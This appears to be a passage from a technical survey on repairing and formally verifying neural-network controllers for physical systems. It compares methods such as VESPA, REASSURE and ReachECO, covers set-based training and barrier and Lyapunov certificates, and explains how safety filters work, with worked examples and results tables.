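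The number of steps traced back from a violation can determine whether retraining helps. In the faulty small loop, going back two steps leads to 2.848, where no training can help, but going back eight leads to 2.2, where a better action solves the problem. VESPA goes back ten steps on CartPole, a number chosen by experiment. On MountainCar it goes back all 200, because the wrong action that made the car miss the goal may have come at any step.

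König and colleagues could not prove six pole-balancing (CartPole) trees safe for 200 steps, despite the trees' near-perfect scores. All six passed a ten-step check, the length covered by the earlier proof by Bastani and colleagues, but for one tree the verifier got no further than 27 steps. Another tree does fail, but from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a start. CartPole's reward measures exactly the right thing, since it counts every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, but averaging it over many runs still hides rare failures.

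They then retrained 24 other CartPole trees and 12 MountainCar trees, several times each. For comparison, they repeated the procedure without the traced-back regions, so all training runs started from ordinary states.

| Result | Before | With traced-back regions | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps verified | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average score (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
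| CartPole: runs in which the verifier ran out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| MountainCar: complete proofs | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The method clearly works on MountainCar. The CartPole result is weaker, because no tree reached the full 200 steps. Ordinary starts alone also added 21.4 of the 28.9 steps, so much of the improvement came from further training and from keeping only trees that the verifier could follow at least as far as before. The traced-back regions mainly saved time, since two rounds of training with them achieved what otherwise took ten. Their benefit may be larger than these results show, because the memory limit cut short most of the runs that used them.

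The CartPole score probably fell because training runs ended at step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. The median score after retraining was still 492, so a minority of poor trees accounts for most of the fall.

The memory problem is more fundamental. These trees have a depth of seven and so can have up to 128 leaves, which means the thresholds can cut a single box into 128 pieces at every step. VESPA discards duplicates and boxes that lie inside others, but unlike BBReach it never merges boxes into a larger one, so the number of boxes can grow quickly.

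MountainCar is easier because it has two state variables instead of four, the car always starts at rest, and the verifier can drop a set of states once the set reaches the goal. A tree specifies exactly what the controller does in each box, but the reachable set can still break into more boxes than a computer can store.

### Changing a network in one place

A repair would be less risky if it changed the controller only where it fails. In a table of cells, one can simply overwrite an entry. In an ordinary network, every weight affects many states, as even the two-neuron version of the small loop's controller shows:

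u = 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

A small change to the action at one safe state can make a distant state unsafe. Suppose we want a slightly weaker push at x = 1, so we multiply the last term by 1.1. The action at x = 1 changes from −0.5 to −0.45, but the action at x = 2.4 changes from −0.5 to −0.31. The next state after 2.4 is then 2.57 instead of 2.38. Because 2.57 is in the losing set, the run leaves [−3, 3] two steps later.

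Santa Cruz and colleagues reduce this problem by using lattice networks, which store their affine functions directly as weights. Their method finds the function active at the failing state and changes it so that the next state is safe. It must also ensure that the network still selects this function there, and that a set of states already proved safe remains safe. Both tasks become convex optimisation problems, which are usually quick to solve. However, the method repairs one state at a time, and only if the violation occurs on the next step.

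For ordinary ReLU networks, Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, introduced REASSURE, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small second network. Suppose the outputs are wrong in one affine region, and adding an affine correction p(x) would fix them. REASSURE builds a function g(x) from ReLU neurons that equals 1 throughout the region and falls steeply to 0 just outside it. It then adds

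ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K)

to the network's output, where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in either direction. Inside the region, g = 1 and the two terms reduce to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is exactly p. Where g = 0, neither term can be positive, so nothing changes. The added function is continuous, so it also affects a narrow strip around the region. Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, no neighbouring region that was correct becomes incorrect.

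In one test, a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance network gave the wrong advice in 87 regions where it should have advised a strong right turn because an intruder was approaching from the left. REASSURE fixed all 87 in about 2.5 seconds and did not make the advice wrong in any of the 79 regions checked for the mirror-image rule. A competing method that adjusts the weights of a single layer also fixed all 87, but when it adjusted the last hidden layer, it made the advice wrong in 66% of those 79 regions.

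Repairs can add more parameters than the original network has. Each repaired region needed 66 new parameters on average, so 87 regions need about 5,700, compared with about 3,000 in the original network.

REASSURE also requires a specification of the acceptable outputs in each region. For the aircraft, the rule about turning right gives this. When a violation appears eight steps after the mistake, someone first has to work out which earlier action to change and what to change it to.

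### ReachECO: searching for the right action

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, carries out this search for controllers that apply one constant action in each cell. It alternates between calculating forwards and searching backwards:

1. It computes the reachable boxes one control step at a time, cuts them along the cell boundaries, and also encloses the motion between control instants.
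2. If the controller's action could take a box into an unsafe or known losing state, it looks for another action that avoids this.
3. If no action works, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for a safe sequence of actions that is one step longer. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the start.
4. Once it has at least one safe sequence for every failing box, a constraint solver chooses one action per cell so that all the failures disappear together. The solver prefers actions close to the original ones.
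5. It makes the changes and resumes the forward calculation at the earliest step they could affect.

Suppose the faulty small loop can start anywhere in [2, 2.2]. The forward calculation first reaches an unsafe state at step 8. No action at any of steps 1 to 7 can keep the whole box safe, but an action of −0.5 at the start takes [2, 2.2] to [1.9, 2.14], and the states keep shrinking from there. The repair therefore changes one entry in the table, the action for the cell between 2 and 2.3. If ReachECO had been given the information that states above 2.5 are losing, it would have found the same repair by looking one step ahead instead of eight.

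The solver is needed because repairs can conflict. Two boxes in the same cell may need different actions, for instance if one must steer left around an obstacle and the other right. Each cell can have only one action, so the solver looks for another combination of safe sequences. If there is none, ReachECO searches further back, where the two boxes may have been in different cells.

The experiments used weightless controllers, whose logic circuits already convert each measurement into bits that identify the cell. ReachECO includes a small extra circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the output only in those cells.

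Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the method:

- *Soundness*: if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting set enters an unsafe state within the time limit. If the reachable set stops growing beyond itself, the guarantee has no time limit.
- *Termination*: with finitely many cells, candidate actions and time steps, ReachECO always stops, with either a safe controller or the answer "unknown".
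- *Completeness*: if ReachECO tries every available action, and some choice of one action per cell would pass its check, it finds a safe controller.

Termination and completeness also assume that the solver always finds a joint choice if one exists. Unlike retraining, the search is guaranteed to terminate, because the finite table allows only finitely many candidate controllers and each failure adds a condition that rules out the current one.

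The completeness theorem is limited because the check uses over-approximations. The answer "unknown" can mean that the bounds were too loose or the cells too large, even if the plant can be controlled safely. Trying every action is also usually impractical, so the experiments used short lists of actions. ReachECO finds a repair only if those lists contain the actions the repair needs.

### Repairing a cruise control

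The main test was a cruise control whose two state variables were the gap to the car in front and the relative speed. The starting set covered about 96% of the states in which the cars are getting closer, are less than 100 metres apart and can still avoid a collision. In simulation, the five weightless controllers collided in 12% to 33% of runs before repair. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so in this case the repair did not reduce performance.

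The losing set has a simple formula here, because a car cannot avoid a collision once its stopping distance reaches the gap. Kresse and colleagues gave this formula to some methods and only the definition of a collision to others. The times for proved controllers include verification, except in the REASSURE row, which gives only the repair time.

| Method | Given in advance | Time (seconds) | States with a changed action | Proved safe |
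|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | losing set | 2 | 8% | yes |
| Retrained weightless controller | losing set | 25 | 97% | yes |
| Retrained ReLU network | losing set | 1,760 | 48% | yes |
| ReLU network with REASSURE patch | losing set | 88 | 1% | no verdict |
| ReachECO | unsafe states | 19 | 13% | yes |
| ReLU network retrained to keep its distance | unsafe states | 47 | 41% | no |

ReachECO was by far the fastest, but the methods were not tested under quite the same conditions. The ReLU networks were checked with a different verifier and were safer to begin with, colliding in 12.7% of simulated runs. The percentages also count even tiny changes. The average change was no larger for the retrained ReLU network than for the controllers that ReachECO repaired with the losing set.

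The REASSURE patch altered the fewest states and added 2,350 parameters. Nobody has proved the patched network safe, because the verifier does not support its structure.

In the 19-second run, Kresse and colleagues also let ReachECO try only full braking. Without the losing set, it had to look at least eleven steps ahead to find a repair, and eleven candidate actions allow up to 285 billion sequences over eleven steps. Full braking is always the safest choice in this problem, but other plants may have no such action.

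In tests with starting gaps of up to 30 metres, information about the losing set made ReachECO faster. With eleven candidate actions, it took an average of 163 seconds without this information, 29 seconds when it recorded the losing states it found along the way, and three seconds with the exact losing set.

This cruise control is also more a test problem than a realistic model of a car. It allows braking at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

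### Docking and driving around obstacles

No tool in the competition solved the spacecraft docking problem. Kresse and colleagues trained three weightless controllers for it instead of using the competition's network. ReachECO certified all three until the spacecraft docks, over more than 850 control steps compared with the competition's 40. Its candidate repairs were the actions of a simple backup controller that steers towards the docking point at 0.15 metres per second.

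The three controllers needed very different amounts of repair. One passed without changes. Another never broke the speed limit in simulation but still needed changes in five cells. The last broke the limit in about 24% of simulated runs from the starting set and needed changes in 3,309 cells. That is less than 0.001% of its roughly 689 million cells, but the patch takes about 6,400 lookup tables on the chip, compared with 2,048 in the controller's own two layers.

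The patches were much smaller because they only had to cover cells the spacecraft can reach. Kresse and colleagues estimated that patching every cell from which the next step could be unsafe, including cells the spacecraft never reaches, would need at least 87,000 to 120,000 lookup tables. Repairing each controller took 15 to 65 minutes.

In the remaining test, a car with four state variables had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. The simulated runs almost never visit some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the changes there removed rare failures or only made up for loose bounds.

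None of these three systems has more than four state variables. The forward calculation would be harder for larger systems, as VESPA's memory problem shows, and ReachECO would also have to search for safe sequences of actions.

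## Can one keep an ordinary neural network and still have a guarantee?

ReachECO can repair a controller one cell at a time because it works on controllers made of cells. An ordinary network has no cells. A designer who wants to keep such a network can either train it so that a verifier can bound its behaviour tightly or add a second program, a *safety filter*, that replaces any unsafe action the network proposes.

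### Training a network to be easy to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. Take the two-neuron controller of the small loop and add two neurons that cancel each other:

u = 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5) + 5 ReLU(x + 1) − 5 ReLU(x + 1).

The action is the same as before at every state, but interval arithmetic treats the last two terms as independent. On [−2, 2] each of these terms can reach 15 in size, so the bounds on u widen from ±2 to ±17. Replacing the two fives with zeros would remove the extra error and keep the same four neurons. Simulation cannot reveal the difference between the two networks, and training that rewards only good behaviour does nothing to remove it.

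*Set-based training* does penalise it. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) introduced the method for networks that classify inputs. At each training step, the program represents all inputs within a distance ε of a training example as a zonotope and computes a second zonotope that encloses the network's outputs. The loss depends on both the position and the size of this output set. Each point in the set gets its own gradient, and the size penalty pulls each point towards the centre. A smaller output set means that the network reacts less to errors in its input and that a verifier carries forward less over-approximation.

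Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to controllers. Their algorithm trains the controller alongside a *critic*, a second network that predicts the total future reward. In the full version, the critic's loss for one example is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d,

where y is the value the critic should predict, c and d are the centre and width of its output set, and η sets how much the width matters. The controller's own training includes a similar penalty on the width of its set of possible actions.

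Wendl and colleagues found that adversarial training made controllers resist the kind of perturbation used in training, but did not improve their provable worst-case performance over ordinary training. The set-trained controllers could be verified with errors in the measured state up to nine times as large.

Training for this robustness takes longer. On a navigation task, ten rounds took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, or 12.4 seconds if the critic also processed sets. It can also make the controllers more cautious, and one simulated quadrotor climbed to its target more slowly. The training doesn't prove anything by itself, so the finished network still has to pass a verifier.

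### Putting the specification into the loss

Set-based training makes the network's output less sensitive, but it does not look at where the plant goes. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, include the whole closed loop. At every training step, CROWN computes a box around the reachable states at each time step. The bounds of these boxes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the boxes. The loss combines several terms:

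- *Goal*: the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal.
- *Overlap*: the volume that each box shares with the goal, which training should increase, or with an obstacle, which it should reduce.
- *Volume*: the product of the box's side lengths.
- *Invariance*: the change in the box's bounds from one step to the next, counted only late in the run.

They tested this on a unicycle model that had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. A network with 64 hidden neurons reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of the boxes touched an obstacle. They also trained a single affine formula with the same kind of loss. It avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes overlapped one of them, so the quick verifier could not prove it safe. The simpler controller was harder to verify here because the plant is nonlinear and a single formula has less freedom to steer along a path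 with tight bounds.

In another experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues varied only the weight on the volume term, training the same kind of controller with a weight of 4 and again with a weight of 0.05. The simulated runs were almost identical, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight.

With the invariance term, the box at step 23 fitted inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the earlier box. That box is about 5.5 units long and one unit wide, while the goal is a square with sides of one unit. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle stays near the goal forever, but not that it stays inside the goal.

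The largest test used a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, which flew past two obstacles in 20 steps. All these plants are discrete-time models, so the proofs do not cover the motion between steps. Chaudhury and colleagues also point out that penalties in a loss are not hard constraints, so training may end with a controller that violates the specification.

### Same architecture, different weights

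The 2026 competition included a direct test of set-based training. A robot with four state variables starts at rest somewhere in a small square. It must drive around an obstacle and be in the goal region after six seconds, or 30 control steps. The organisers supplied two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One came from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues report these times in seconds:

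| Tool | Standard network | Set-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 |

CORA verified the set-trained network about 180 times faster than the standard one, which it verified only by repeatedly splitting the problem. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one. In Wendl and colleagues' own tests on a navigation task, four tools verified the set-trained controller and only two verified the standard one.

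The two competition networks have the same architecture, so they have the same upper bound on their number of affine regions. The difference in verification time must come from the weights, which makes the number of layers and neurons a poor guide to how hard a particular network will be to verify. The weights also affect how the robot drives, so part of the speedup may come from a route that is easier to verify. The experiment with the volume term suggests that the route doesn't explain all of the speedup, because there the bounds tightened while the motion hardly changed.

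### Training a controller together with its certificate

These proofs mostly cover a fixed number of steps. For unlimited time, a designer can train the controller together with a second network that serves as its certificate. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, used a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

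- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B decreases along the motion wherever B(x) = 0.

A run could become unsafe only by passing from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, which the last condition prevents. Zhao and colleagues trained both networks on sampled states until no sample violated a condition. A solver then checked the conditions at all the other states. In their main example, a car following a straight path, the controller had five hidden neurons and the barrier had ten.

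*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate check. Its training loss covers whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid.

Other work trains a Lyapunov function with the controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, start with a small training region and enlarge it to include the states that successful runs pass through. They then search for states where the function fails to decrease and train on those. The resulting sets of starting states were between five and 150,000 times as large as those from earlier methods, but for systems with more than four state variables most of the evidence is empirical:

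| System | State variables | Strongest result | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and others | 2 | full proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | full proof | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | proof that one set is invariant | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | over a million simulated runs | – |

The full proofs show only that every run enters a small set around the target, because the method cannot verify a decrease arbitrarily close to the target. For the full quadrotor, long searches still found states that violated the conditions, even though all simulated runs converged. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a related method for plants whose parameters vary, has the same gap between training and proof. Its first training stage ends once violations fall below 1% and the search adds few new ones, so counterexamples may remain.

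The certificate's structure can make the remaining proof smaller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, keep an ordinary ReLU controller but give the Lyapunov function the form

V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|².

G is a network built to scale every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V(x) is therefore at least ½μ²|x|², so it is positive everywhere except at the target, whatever the weights are. A mixed-integer program then only has to verify, cell by cell, that V decreases from one step to the next.

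They tested controllers with 177 parameters on two plants, each with two state variables. For a pendulum, the structured function passed in the first round of verification in all five runs, while an unstructured network needed 5.4 rounds on average. The certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed averaged 132 for the structured function, compared with 40 for the unstructured network and 60 for a simple quadratic function. Training and proof together took about four minutes.

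The quadratic function did better on the other plant, a vehicle following a circular path. After a procedure that extends the verified region without retraining, its certified area averaged 56, compared with 24 for the structured network. A more flexible certificate is therefore not always better. These proofs do not cover a small neighbourhood of the target.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter lets a designer use a network that no verifier has examined. It relies on a *controlled invariant set* S, a set of safe states from each of which some available action keeps the next state in S. An invariant set belongs to one particular closed loop, but a controlled invariant set depends only on the plant and its actuators. In each control period:

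1. The network proposes an action for the measured state x.
2. The filter uses the plant model to predict the next state under that action.
3. If the predicted state lies in S and the action respects the actuator limits, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that keeps the state in S, usually one close to the proposal.

If the run starts in S, there is always a suitable action, so the state stays in S forever.

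For the small loop, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, take S = [−2, 2]. From x = 2, the next state is 2.4 + u, so the filter allows an action only if u lies in [−4.4, −0.4]. The actuator can apply only actions between −0.5 and 0.5, which narrows the choice to [−0.5, −0.4]. If the network proposes 0.3, the filter applies −0.4 instead and the state stays at 2. When x is between −1.25 and 1.25, the filter allows every action the actuator can apply, so it never intervenes.

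The clipped controller is already known to keep the state in [−2, 2], so an allowed action always exists there. This argument does not depend on the network that proposes the actions, so a designer could use a network of any size and retrain it without repeating the proof.

The choice of S matters. If the safe set is [−3, 3], a filter that used all of it as S would fail, because from states near the edges the system will leave the safe set whatever the controller does. The interval [−2.5, 2.5] works, and lets the network act freely up to about 1.67 instead of 1.25.

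### A fast filter for piecewise-affine plants

Finding the closest allowed action is easy in one dimension. But for a piecewise-affine plant, a large S is usually a union of many shapes, and choosing which one the next state should land in is a discrete decision. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems*, note that such filters must solve mixed-integer problems while the machine is running, which makes them unsuitable for large or fast systems.

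An earlier paper from the same group avoids this. He, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and safe learning-based control of piecewise affine systems*, assume that a safe backup controller is available for every state in S. Their filter mixes the backup action u_b with the proposed action u_p:

u = u_b + λ(u_p − u_b),

and uses the largest λ between 0 and 1 for which the action is allowed and the next state lies in S. A value of 1 leaves the proposal unchanged, and 0 gives the backup. In the small loop at x = 2, with a backup of −0.5 and a proposal of 0.3, the largest λ is 0.125, which again gives u = −0.4.

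The calculation is fast because only λ is unknown. The measured state determines which of the plant's affine formulas applies, so the next state is an affine function of λ. Each face of a polyhedral piece of S gives a linear inequality in λ, and an ellipsoidal piece gives one quadratic inequality. The filter solves these with explicit formulas, takes the largest value of λ that any piece permits, and reduces it if the actuator limits require. With several inputs, the result may not be the allowed action closest to the proposal, because the filter searches only along the line between the two actions.

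He and colleagues tested the filter on a model of a car's sideways and turning motion, with two state variables, nine regions and a control period of 50 milliseconds. The controller, a network with three hidden layers, imitated a model predictive controller. The table gives the computing time per action, the total cost of a run (lower is better) and the share of runs that stayed within the limits.

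| Pieces in S | Filter | Time (ms) | Cost | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0.004 | 4.78 | 19.5% |
| 30 | line search | 0.21 | 4.80 | 100% |
| 30 | mixed-integer | 84.5 | 4.80 | 100% |
| 10 | line search | 0.18 | 4.96 | 97.7% |
| 10 | mixed-integer | 44.2 | 5.82 | 97.7% |

With 30 pieces, the mixed-integer filter took longer than the control period, so it could not have run in real time on that computer. The line search was about 400 times faster and raised the cost by only 0.5% compared with the unfiltered network.

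### Objections to filters

A filter guarantees safety, but the machine may still fail to do its job. If the network in the small loop always proposes 0.3, the state drifts up to 2 and the filter holds it there indefinitely. A larger S reduces the interference, and so does training the network with the filter in place, so it learns to propose actions that work well after filtering. He and colleagues can train this way because their formulas are differentiable almost everywhere. With ten pieces in S, this training cut the cost from 4.96 to 4.77 and raised the share of safe runs to 100%. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) reports that, in a real-world driving test, a verified certificate helped a vehicle avoid obstacles and left its normal driving unchanged between interventions.

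The proof also applies only while the filter is in place and working, because the network has no guarantee of its own. Checking the network against a control envelope in advance, as VerSAILLE does, makes the filter unnecessary, but every change to the network requires a new check.

The most serious objection is that the filter also needs a proof, which published filters do not always have. He and colleagues obtained S by testing a grid of 10,000 states and fitting polyhedra and ellipsoids to those from which the car could reach a known invariant set in seven steps. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee an invariant set. The 100% in the table is therefore a simulation result, and the failures with ten pieces show that the approximation can matter. Their method also assumes an exact plant model with no disturbances. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that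 several earlier learned barriers were never verified, but it also assumes that some action within the actuator limits satisfies all the constraints.

A filter's proof can still be much easier than a proof about the network, because it involves only the plant, the set S and the backup. A margin can cover model errors. In the small loop, for example, if a disturbance of up to 0.05 can push the state outwards, the filter only has to tighten its limit at x = 2 from −0.4 to −0.45, which the actuator can still deliver.

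The filter, rather than the controller, therefore needs a simple, checkable structure. The network used by He and colleagues can be as complicated as they like, but S has to be a short list of polyhedra and ellipsoids for the filter to run in a fraction of a millisecond. In higher dimensions, such a list can become too long or too crude. A neural network can describe S instead, but then one has to verify both that network and the claim that a safe action exists everywhere in S.
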